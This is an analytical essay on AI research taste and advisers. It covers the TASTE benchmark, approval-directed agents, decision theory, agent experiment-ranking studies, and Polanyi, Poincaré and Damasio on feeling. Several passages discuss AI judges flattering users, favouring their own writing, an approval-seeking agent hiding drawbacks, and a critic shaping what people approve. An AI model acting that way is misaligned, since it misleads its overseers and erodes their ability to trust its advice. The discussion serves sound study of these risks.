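Reviewers can often check a criticism of a finished paper against its text, but they can't check a research proposal's text to see whether it is worth pursuing. Baig and colleagues therefore used experienced safety researchers' choices as the right answers in their *TASTE* benchmark, which they designed to keep only choices that other researchers would probably share.

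Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate questions that could have prompted each proposal, added questions of their own, and eventually kept 45. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and a series of steps, mostly run by language models, reduced each set to three. Because a model had already discarded the proposals it rated as weak, the remaining ones may differ mainly in ways that language models are poor at detecting.

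Four of the ten researchers scored the three proposals for each question. They scored alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark if one researcher's revised scores put them at least two points apart on the five-point scale and that researcher reported strong confidence in both scores. This gave 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues let each proposal appear in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

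Baig and colleagues estimated how an expert would do on the benchmark by using the scores of the two researchers who had rated the same proposals but had not taken part in the labeller's discussion. When the two proposals answered different questions, there was often nobody outside the discussion who had scored both, so they picked one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two. The result matched the label in 77% of the 85 pairs that weren't tied. A different choice of which pairs to drop under the ten-appearance limit could have moved this estimate to between 70% and 82%. Their summary of the work also gives a figure of 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

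### What the models got wrong

Nineteen models then predicted which proposal the researcher had preferred. Baig and colleagues showed each model every pair in both orders, with and without the questions that had prompted the proposals, and averaged its answers. In a separate version of the test, they asked the models to use their own research taste instead of predicting a researcher's preference. The models had the researchers' rubric in both versions. The table gives the results for six of the models.

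| Model | Accuracy when predicting the researcher | Accuracy when using its own taste |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 45% |

The main result is the range of scores in the middle column, from 41% to 60%. A model that guessed would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs its score could fall ten points to either side by chance. If nineteen models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them reached 60%. There is some further evidence in Fable 5's favour. When Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% on pairs, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other models improved with more reasoning in both settings.

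The nineteen models averaged about 52% accuracy both when predicting a researcher's preferences and when using their own taste. Individual models moved by up to eleven points in either direction, which is too little to interpret with so few pairs. If the models knew the researchers' taste accurately and had different tastes of their own, accuracy should have dropped when they switched to their own. It didn't, but this can't show that the models have no taste of their own, because most predicted the researchers so badly that they had little accuracy to lose.

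Many models gave different answers when the two proposals swapped places. The largest average change in the probability assigned to a proposal was 25 percentage points, for Qwen3.7-Max. Some of this was randomness, since asking Qwen3.7-Max the same question again in the same order changed its answer by 16 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though averaging over both orders should have cancelled any simple bias towards one position.

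The models also gave too much weight to the questions that had prompted the proposals. Under the rubric, raters were supposed to judge an idea's merits, not how well it answered the question. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, Fable 5 was right only 31% of the time when it saw the question and 47% when it didn't. On the other 74 pairs, it was right 69% of the time with the questions shown. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

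In a separate test, Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.83, but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' choices better (0.36 to 0.51) but had a weak or negative correlation with the models' own choices (−0.22 to 0.12). This suggests that the models could partly recognise a quality that the researchers rewarded but gave it too little weight.

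Showing the models some of the researchers' earlier scores and comments along with the rubric, which should have helped with the weighting, raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The justifications suggest that the models often learned shallow rules, such as that a certain researcher marks down projects that use a lot of synthetic data. Such a rule is a belief about the researcher's preferences, and it may be true, but it doesn't explain why the researcher thought those projects were weak.

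### Which experts, and when

Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals agreed with that of a researcher outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments held with strong confidence, 42% for those held with medium confidence, and 49% overall, so discussion alone did not produce agreement.

The rise in agreement for confident judgments probably reflects more than persuasion, because agreement was measured against people who were not in the conversation. It is also more than the benefit of pooling two opinions. When Baig and colleagues averaged the two partners' original scores, agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% for confident judgments before discussion. The partners presumably corrected misreadings and told each other about earlier work. The samples are small, though, and the 68%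 is based on only about 60 comparisons.

When Baig and colleagues presented the benchmark on a forum, one commenter objected that the researchers had discussed their verdicts and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that models can use reasoning time as a substitute for discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

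Even a perfect knowledge of experts' preferences can only do so well when the experts disagree. Suppose a share q of experts prefers the first proposal in every pair and the rest prefer the second. Two experts picked at random then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 68% between two experts corresponds to an 80 to 20 split in opinion. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a single expert 80% of the time, more often than two experts match each other. At 53% agreement the split is about 62 to 38, and the same judge would match an expert only 62% of the time. A low score can therefore reflect disagreement among the experts as well as a lack of knowledge in the judge. A judge could also score above the expert figure of 77%, since on the same assumptions one that always picked the majority's choice would score about 87%.

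Each label in *TASTE*, however, records one researcher's view rather than a majority view. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. Other researchers agree with most of these labels, which is why Baig and colleagues could use them. But a model trained to score well on the benchmark would learn the taste of those three people at least as much as the field's.

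"What others value" can thus mean one researcher's choice, the majority's choice, or the choice people make after talking. *TastyBench* uses a fourth meaning, the field's preferences as shown by its citations over several years. It ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, on the theory that other researchers soon adopt a useful method. A model can't predict all of these with one answer, and if nobody tells it which one to predict, its training will determine which one it predicts.

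### Predicting approval on reflection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2014 building agents around this kind of prediction. His approval-directed agent takes the action it expects its human overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. He contrasted it with a goal-directed agent, which picks actions by how well they serve some goal.

An approval-directed agent needs to predict approval but doesn't need to want it. An agent that wanted high ratings could get them by flattering the overseer or hiding an action's drawbacks. Neither would help if the agent ranked actions by the rating the overseer would give knowing the drawbacks. An AI critic can likewise predict a team's judgment without wanting its approval. To predict what the team will think of a proposal this afternoon, it should account for their haste and their fondness for the person who wrote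 it, but it should leave both out when predicting what they would think after careful study.

Some of the researchers' disagreements in *TASTE* come from misreadings and gaps in knowledge, most of which more time would remove. Others come from different expectations about what will work, which often only an experiment can resolve. Where the researchers would still weigh a proposal's merits differently, the critic would have to report which ranking follows from each researcher's weights.

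Predictions of what people would think on reflection are also hard to check, because companies have plenty of records of quick verdicts and very few of verdicts reached after a month's thought. A critic with its own favourite proposal could always claim that the team would come to prefer it. The researchers' discussions in *TASTE* are an easy way to approximate reflection. Critiques from the models that Saunders and colleagues trained are another, since people who read them notice flaws they would have missed.

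In giving this help, the critic chooses which flaws to show people, so it partly decides what they will approve. If it also predicts what they would approve on reflection, it could make its own predictions come true. Having several critics would help only if they differed, and Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers tend to raise the same points. Human reviewers rarely do, so they are still a valuable check.

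### Biased judges

AI judges have several known biases, which raises the question of whether any of them is a preference. Sensitivity to order is the easiest to classify. A model that wanted a particular project to go ahead would still favour it after the project moved from first to second in the order of presentation, so a judge that changes its mind when the order changes is not attached to either project.

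The models' excessive attention to the question is harder to classify. It counts as an as-if preference for proposals that answer the question, because the models showed it consistently and against the rubric's instructions. It most likely comes from training, since developers reward language models for answering what users ask. But hiding the question changes the models' choices between the same two proposals, so the bias favours a proposal's fit with the text of the question. Nothing in these results suggests that the models wanted any of the proposals carried out.

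Favouring one's own work looks more like a motive. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models tended to rate their own writing above that of people and other models, and that models better at recognising their own text did so more strongly. Loyalty could explain this, but so could shared standards. If a model judges by the same standards it learned to write by, it will rate its own text highly even without recognising it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing only the name on a text. If the score changed with the name, authorship itself would be affecting the verdict; if it stayed the same, the model would be repeating as a judge whatever mistakes it made as a writer.

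Some AI judges approve too readily. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that AI assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested, however, were often too harsh. The difference probably comes largely from the task, since the reviewers were told to find faults in a stranger's paper, while the assistants were talking to someone with feelings about the text. A standing preference for particular kinds of research wouldn't explain why the same sort of system is too generous in one setting and too critical in another.

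People often prefer praise, so an assistant that flatters them may be accurately predicting their immediate reactions, like a reward model trained on hurried raters.

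## Ranking ideas and deciding which to pursue

A team with accurate forecasts for all its proposals still doesn't know which to fund first. Suppose the attack-inventing project has an 80% chance of success, which would be worth 10 on the team's scale, and the study of the defended model has a 10% chance of success, which would be worth 100. If failure is worth nothing, their expected values are:

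- attack-inventing project: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- study of the defended model: 0.1 × 100 = 10

So the study comes first. If the team then decides that a successful study would be worth only 60, the study's expected value falls to 6 and the attack-inventing project, at 8, ranks above it, even though nobody has changed a forecast. Two advisers who agreed on each project's chance of success could therefore rank the projects in opposite orders, and no experiment would show that either had made a factual mistake.

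The team doesn't need exact numbers, though. The attack-inventing project is eight times as likely to succeed, so the study should come first only if its success would be worth more than eight times as much as the other project's. An adviser can ask the team in plain words whether it would be. If the study took eight months instead of four, the team should compare it with the best two four-month projects it could run in that time. Once the team has supplied the values, ranking the projects takes only forecasting and arithmetic.

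### What an experiment is worth before anyone runs it

A small experiment is often valuable only because it informs a larger decision. Decision theorists measure this with the expected value of information, which is the value of the team's best choice after seeing each possible result, averaged over the results, minus the value of its best choice now.

Suppose the team can fund only one of the two projects but could first run a two-week pilot of the study. If the full study would succeed, the pilot gives a good result 90% of the time. If it would fail, the pilot gives a good result 20% of the time. The chance of a good result is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

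After a good result, the study's chance of success rises from 10% to 0.09/0.27, or one in three. If success is worth 100, its expected value rises to 33.3, so the team should fund it. After a bad result, the study's chance of success falls to about 1.4%, and the team should fund the attack-inventing project, worth 8. Running the pilot first is worth 0.27 × 33.3 + 0.73 × 8 = 14.84. The best choice without the pilot is worth 10, so the information is worth 4.84. The team should run the pilot if it values two weeks of work at less than 4.84.

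The same pilot, with the same probabilities, is worth less if a successful study is worth less.

| Value of a successful study | Best choice without the pilot | Best choice after a good result | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Study (10) | Study (33.3) | 4.84 |
| 60 | Attack-inventing project (8) | Study (20) | 3.24 |
| 20 | Attack-inventing project (8) | Attack-inventing project (8) | 0 |

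In the last row, even a good result wouldn't change the team's choice, so the pilot is useless however uncertain its outcome.

To rank experiments by usefulness, an adviser needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. Ranking them by how much they reduce uncertainty would avoid questions of value, but it would put a coin toss above the pilot, because the outcome of a toss is completely uncertain beforehand and completely known afterwards. The utility function sets the value of the projects and puts the cost of the experiment on the same scale. It has to be somebody's, but the calculation works equally well if it isn't the adviser's.

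### Can an adviser just report probabilities?

This suggests that the AI could supply the forecasts and people could supply the values. In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about whether scientists could work that way. Both sides accepted that choosing one problem over another takes a value judgment, but they disagreed about whether the rest of a scientist's work does too.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter even there, because scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be much more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

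Kanke's agents faced a version of this problem when they set the thresholds their experiments had to pass. For one paper, four of their proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and one required 8. Three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea, but only the three experiments with the 5-point threshold passed.

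Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. He suggested that their proper job is to assign probabilities instead. For example, tests on a sample might make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which use is intended. The problem is worse for general scientific laws, because people rely on them in many decisions where the consequences of a mistake vary greatly.

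Rudner had already answered the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that to determine that a hypothesis has probability p is to accept the hypothesis that its probability is p, which again requires a value judgment. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that a forecaster who says "10%" is expressing a degree of belief, not accepting a second hypothesis about it. The forecaster can be 10% sure without first deciding that the evidence for "10%" is strong enough.

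That reply seems right, but forecasters still have to decide when to stop checking. An AI that estimates 10% after a minute's reasoning might estimate 20% after an hour's. Whether the extra hour is worthwhile depends on what the team will do with the estimate.

Advisers also have to put their beliefs into a form that other people can use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for science advisers, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate. The form could matter on the five-point scale in *TASTE*, where a reviewer who thinks a proposal falls halfway between a 2 and a 3 has to choose one. Rounding down might end a good project and rounding up might waste four months, and the proposal's merits don't determine which mistake is worse.

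An AI adviser that followed Jeffrey would give its forecasts and then a conditional ranking, such as "the study comes first if its success is worth more than eight times as much". If Rudner and Steele are right, some values would still affect how long the adviser checks its forecasts and how it rounds them. But it can take those values from the team. For example, it can round down if the team has said that wasted months are worse than missed chances. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgments they make. The adviser could do this by listing the values it has assumed next to its ranking.

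### When an idea deserves pursuit

It can be rational to pursue an idea that will probably fail. Jeffrey takes an extreme case from Plato's *Meno*, where Meno doubts that anyone can discover what they don't already know. Socrates replies in part that we will be better and braver if we inquire anyway. Jeffrey reads this as a claim about expected value. He gives knowledge a value of 1,000, "for amusement", and finds that inquiry is rational even if there is only a 0.001 chance that it can produce knowledge. If wasted effort has a value of −1, the expected value of inquiry is 0.001 × 1,000 − 0.999 × 1, which is just above zero.

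He adds that faith in inquiry means committing to a course of action, not accepting that some thesis is true. Whoever carries out the inquiry has to make that commitment, but someone else could do the calculation that supports it.

In his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879), the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce asked how to divide a limited research budget among several investigations. He concluded that the budget is best spent when an extra dollar would bring the same benefit from more accurate knowledge in each investigation. The first dollars spent on a question usually improve our knowledge more than later ones, so this rule favours questions that few people have studied. In later work, Peirce recommended giving priority to hypotheses that take very few resources to test, even when they are unlikely to be true.

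AI agents have made some tests very cheap. In Kanke's study, a single agent's five experiments cost about $15 on average, including proposing, building and running them. At that price the team could run all five without worrying much about their order. It would still have to choose which results justified a full-scale study and which were worth its researchers' limited time to read.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He argued that scientists should accept the approach that has been most successful at solving important problems so far, but can rationally pursue one that is making faster progress, even if it is far behind overall. Early nineteenth-century chemists, for example, could take an interest in Dalton's atomic theory more for its promise than for what it had already explained.

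A judge without preferences could apply Laudan's criterion by estimating how fast each approach is solving problems and using the field's view of how important those problems are. However, the criterion doesn't help much with a new idea with no record of progress, such as the study of the defended model. And if everyone pursued whatever was progressing fastest, nobody would find out whether the alternatives could do better.

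The value of pursuing an idea depends partly on how many other people are pursuing it. An adviser can take that into account, but this is harder when many teams ask similar advisers at the same time. In Kanke's study, the four larger models each worked once alone and once as a team. For one paper, all eight runs listed the same experiment first, a check of the paper's correctness argument. The first check might be very useful, but the eighth would add almost nothing.

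### Gaps in a supplied standard

Any standard people supply will miss some cases. Suppose the team's rubric doesn't mention misuse, and the attack-inventing project would produce a tool that criminals could also use. The adviser could ask the team how much this matters, or predict what the rubric's writers would say. It could also give a separate ranking for each plausible answer, or apply whatever weight its training gave to misuse.

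Asking takes up the team's time, but the expected value of information can help the adviser decide when to ask. In the earlier example, suppose the adviser knows that the team values a successful study at between 50 and 70. It doesn't need an exact figure, because even at 70 the study's expected value is only 7, below the other project's 8. If the range were 60 to 100, the answer could change the ranking, so asking might be worthwhile.

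Prediction can fill many gaps in what a team has said it values. A good assistant knows that his employer would object to arming criminals even if nobody has written this down. But the team may never have considered how to weigh a small risk of misuse against a better defence, and its members may disagree about it, as experts often do. Their answer might even depend on how the adviser phrased the question. In that case, there may be no fact about the team's values for the adviser to discover.

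Something then has to determine the ranking, but it doesn't have to be the adviser's own preferences. It could be a rule from the designers, such as sending every such case back to a person, or a coin toss, or a habit left by training. A habit that consistently favoured projects with a low risk of misuse would be an as-if preference, but it would be a standing preference only if it also led the system to do things like discourage the team from starting riskier projects.

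The distinction between a preference and a habit may not matter much to the people who receive the advice. If thousands of teams use the same model, its habit will fill the same gap in a rubric the same way each time, which could shift a whole field's choices without anyone intending it. A longer rubric would help with the gaps its writers could foresee. For the rest, the model should at least show that it has made an assumption.

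### How agents ranked their own experiments

Kanke's study shows how current models rank ideas with very little guidance. The prompt told the agents that a small experiment should indicate whether a research direction deserves more investment, and that it is useful only if its outcome isn't obvious in advance. The agents had to decide how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of a clear result when they ranked their experiments.

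Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 experiments. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. Separate agents attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and got results from 412. Three AI auditors judged the results, and 194 experiments counted as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

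Kanke measured the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the experiment passed its threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who gave every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers, so their forecasts were informative. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, did about as well. Searching the literature and designing the experiments didn't measurably improve the agents' forecasts.

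The evidence for their rankings was weaker. An agent's first choice was also the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment that the agent had written down first would have matched the auditors' top choice only 3 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval for the difference −8 to 15), so the study doesn't show that the agents' rankings improved on the order in which they wrote their ideas down.

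The agents mostly kept to that order. In 47% of cases, their first choice was the experiment they had written first, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. They also tended to write down obvious ideas first. Kanke had asked all six models to list follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 61% of the experiments that agents wrote first appeared on one of those lists, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth.

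The auditors' verdicts may have been unfair to the agents. The auditors saw the results before they ranked the experiments and tended to prefer those that had passed, mostly because these gave clearer evidence. But an experiment can be a good choice given what is known beforehand and still turn out uninformative. Two of the three auditors were among the models being tested. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, which gave them little reason to think hard about the order.

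Kanke also found that the agents favoured experiments that were more likely to pass. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. This may not have been a mistake, since an experiment with a nearly even chance of passing has the least predictable outcome. But the pass rates are averages over many experiments, so they don't show whether the agents chose uncertain experiments or a mixture of safe and risky ones.

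The rankings can be explained without assuming that agents are attached to their own ideas, because models that had not proposed the experiments also ranked the one written first at the top in 39% of cases on average. An agent's ranking agreed more with those of judges from the same company than with other judges' rankings, which suggests that habits from shared training guided the rankings where the instructions did not.

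The models did differ consistently in the kind of research they proposed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in non-obvious ways, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to it. The AI reviewers recommended a larger study more often for the Claude models' experiments. A team that chooses one of these models to propose experiments is therefore also choosing a style of research, whether or not the model has any desire to work that way.

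### Proposing what researchers go on to pursue

Zhong and colleagues judged AI research proposals by how closely they matched the work a research community later chose to publish. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, including code generation and automated research, and the researchers compared these with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. The human benchmark was how closely those papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

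The models matched the research community more closely in their choice of problems than in how they planned to tackle them. In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals on automated research as there were human papers. When the prompt described only the area and the model's role as a researcher, the proposals covered 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in the papers. When the agents received topics and could read one another's proposals, they covered 192. The narrow focus, which had looked like a preference for a few tasks, largely disappeared with more direction. The proposals still rarely matched the papers' approaches and research plans.

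A model that proposes something else might have taste that differs from the community's but is no worse. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale of expected success, proposals that matched a 2026 paper scored 15 points lower than the papers. Proposals with no matching paper scored 26 points lower than papers with no matching proposal. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not opportunities that researchers had overlooked.

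The evidence supports that conclusion for many of the proposals, but the comparison favours the papers because researchers had already carried out and published those ideas, while nobody had tested the proposals. Agreement with the community was also a poor guide to quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model but received the lowest ratings. None of the six models was in Kanke's study, so stronger models might do better.

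Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measured how much help stronger models need to arrive at the idea in a particular recent paper. A model asks multiple-choice questions about the idea and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which has access to the idea, picks the answer. If the first model gave that answer probability p, it counts as −log₂ p bits of help. Across 87 deep-learning papers, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of about 70 bits, as much information as the answers to 70 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions.

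A model could have excellent taste and still need those hints, because a field can have many good ideas and a given group publishes only one of them at a time. Wen and colleagues likewise warn that a model doesn't need a very low score to produce good ideas on its own. Comparing whole collections of proposals and papers, as Zhong and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but it still measures how well models predict researchers' choices more directly than it measures how good the models' own choices are.

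### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a more favourable comparison, in which researchers had already chosen the problem. Anthropic picked 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour while using Claude to investigate questions such as why a training run kept crashing. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, won 64%.

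These figures don't show that Claude had better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher's decision had room for improvement. Against those decisions, Opus 4.5 did no better than chance. Anthropic also checked 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of one and 20% of the other would win about 42% overall, but nobody knows how common each kind is in ordinary research.

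In the check, the judge chose the researcher's step 80% of the time, so it does not always favour Claude's suggestions. It could still have a milder bias, because Panickssery and colleagues found that models tend to favour their own writing. The improvement from 51% to 64% is probably more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same selected moments, but a difference of this size on 129 cases is still uncertain.

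When a team wants to know why a training run crashes, its members largely agree on what would count as success. The best next step is then mostly the one most likely to find the cause quickly, so a model can choose it by forecasting. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgment when it has to choose the goals. To decide whether the crash was worth investigating, Claude would need to know how much the training run mattered relative to the other work the researchers could be doing, and the comparison didn't test that.

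## Whether directing and learning research needs wanting

Claude could suggest how to find the cause of a crash because researchers had already decided that the crash mattered. People who direct research also have to notice which questions deserve attention, and then keep working on them for months while most of what they try fails. In people, both abilities seem to depend on strong feelings. If these abilities require such feelings, an AI without them could review proposals competently but couldn't lead an investigation.

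### Passion and scientific interest

In *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research*, a passage from his book *Personal Knowledge*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1958) argues that feelings play a part in science itself. He recalls that Kepler declared he would indulge his "sacred fury" when he announced his third law of planetary motion. The law is true whatever Kepler felt about it, but Polanyi argues that truth alone doesn't earn a fact a place in science. Scientists care about only a tiny fraction of the facts they could establish, and he thinks they select these through passion. Without it, he writes, inquiry would spread into "a desert of trivialities".

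AI agents could easily end up collecting trivial facts, because they can run small experiments with few resources and without tiring. An agent could establish thousands of facts about the prompt-injection team's defence, such as how an attack's chance of success varies with its number of commas, and possibly none would be worth knowing.

Polanyi also gives passion a role before any discovery. In his view, a scientist's sense of beauty suggests which questions are reasonable to explore, which ideas to keep despite some evidence that seems to contradict them, and which apparent connections to dismiss despite some evidence for them. He adds that nobody can define this sense, or the beauty of a work of art, dispassionately.

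But Polanyi also holds that scientific passions can be right or wrong. Kepler's was right because his law was as important as he felt it was, which later centuries confirmed. If a finding turns out to be unimportant, the excitement about it was mistaken, as a belief can be. A judge that could recognise importance in some other way would reach the same verdict without the passion. Polanyi's point about definition doesn't rule out such a judge. A reward model has no definition of a good answer, yet it learns to predict which answers people prefer. It would be harder for a model to recognise, as Kepler did, the importance of something that nobody had valued yet.

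Polanyi's main example also concerns delight more than desire. Kepler already had his law when he celebrated it, and his readers could share his delight without wanting to do anything. A theory that ties desire to pleasure would closely connect delight and desire, but one that ties desire to action would not.

### Ideas that never come to mind

The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that feeling selects ideas before a scientist is aware of them. Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* quotes him as saying that anyone can combine mathematical objects in new ways, but that the possible combinations are infinite and most are of no interest. In another passage, in Brain Pickings' *French Polymath Henri Poincaré on How the Inventor's Mind Works, 1908* (2012), he says that an inventor isn't like a customer looking through samples, because a lifetime would be too short to examine them all. The useless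 combinations never come to mind, except for a few that look somewhat like useful ones.

Poincaré believed that the unconscious mind forms many combinations of ideas, and that the ones that reach consciousness are those that stir the mathematician's feeling for elegance. He also noticed that when a sudden inspiration proved false, it would usually have pleased this feeling if it had been true. So he still needed a proof to learn which elegant ideas were correct. Elegance is a useful filter only because elegant ideas tend to be fruitful, and a system could learn that without enjoying elegance.

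Some programs already filter ideas before examining them. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, uses a neural network to propose promising moves to study in depth, and training adjusts the proposals towards the moves that a deeper search selects. A language model also writes down very few of the possible proposals, although Kanke's agents tended to start with obvious ones. They may need a better filter, but Poincaré's experience doesn't show that the filter has to work through pleasure.

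### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

Brain injuries offer more direct evidence, because they can impair feeling while leaving reasoning largely intact. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people whose strokes or tumours had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. According to Discover's *thinking faster*, they could speak normally, learn new things and follow the logic of a problem, and they scored in the normal range on intelligence tests. But their marriages broke up and they ended up doing odd jobs. Damasio once asked a patient to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The man spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each, then agreed when Damasio suggested one.

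Damasio explains such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a situation turns out well or badly, the brain links that kind of situation with the bodily reaction that accompanied it. When a similar situation comes up, the reaction returns and marks an option as attractive or dangerous before the person has finished reasoning. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio considers the ventromedial area critical to this process. *The role of emotion in decision-making* (2004) adds that damage there disturbs emotional signals while sparing most basic cognitive functions. If the hypothesis is right, an AI that can list endless reasons for and against a project may be in the patient's position.

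Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the hypothesis with the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks, without knowing how many draws they will get. Every card wins some money, and some cards also lose money. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, give the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck.

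| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved from A and B to C and D, while the patients stayed with A and B. Skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, changed in the healthy players as they chose but stayed low in the patients. Bechara and colleagues concluded in 1997 that unconscious biases guide people towards good choices before they know which choices are good.

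Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than the original, rather vague questions had revealed. They had 20 healthy people play with those questions and another 20 with detailed ones, which asked them to rate each deck, give reasons and estimate its average result. The second group knew early on which decks were good, and their choices fitted what they knew, so conscious knowledge could explain the healthy players' success. But Maia and McClelland tested no patients and didn't measure skin conductance, so they couldn't rule out a role for emotional signals. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* defends Damasio by arguing that such criticisms wrongly assume that markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning.

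Chiu and colleagues found that neither explanation fits the way people played. With the original questions, players in the 2004 experiment took an average of 27 cards from deck B and 14 from deck A, although the two decks lose the same amount. With the detailed questions, the averages were 22 and 14.5. Deck B wins nine times in ten, and players seem to have liked winning often. The success both sides were trying to explain was also modest, with players taking only about 59 or 64 of their 100 cards from the good decks. The hypothesis did no better on a task in which people decide how far to pump up a balloon. The Psychologist reports that three studies by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow found little evidence that physiological reactions shape those decisions.

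Even if Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is right about people, it doesn't make feeling necessary for judgment. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the marking usually bypasses the body through what his group calls the as-if body loop. Without the body, the marker is a quick estimate, learned from experience, of how situations of a certain kind turn out, and a value function can supply that estimate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which rejects the hypothesis, notes that in Damasio's account the bodily response comes after the brain has evaluated the situation. The marker would then convey an evaluation the brain had already made.

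The patients also seem to have had more trouble choosing than judging. The man with the two dates gave sensible reasons but couldn't tell when further thought was no longer worth the time, and he accepted a date as soon as someone else suggested one. Bechara and colleagues reported that some patients kept taking cards from the bad decks even after they had realised which strategy was correct.

An adviser can rank proposals without choosing one, but whoever directs an investigation has to act on the ranking, so something has to turn it into a choice. In people, feeling may well do this. A program can do it with a short instruction, such as to stop deliberating once another hour is unlikely to be worth the time, and then take the option ranked first.

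### Obstacles in a long investigation

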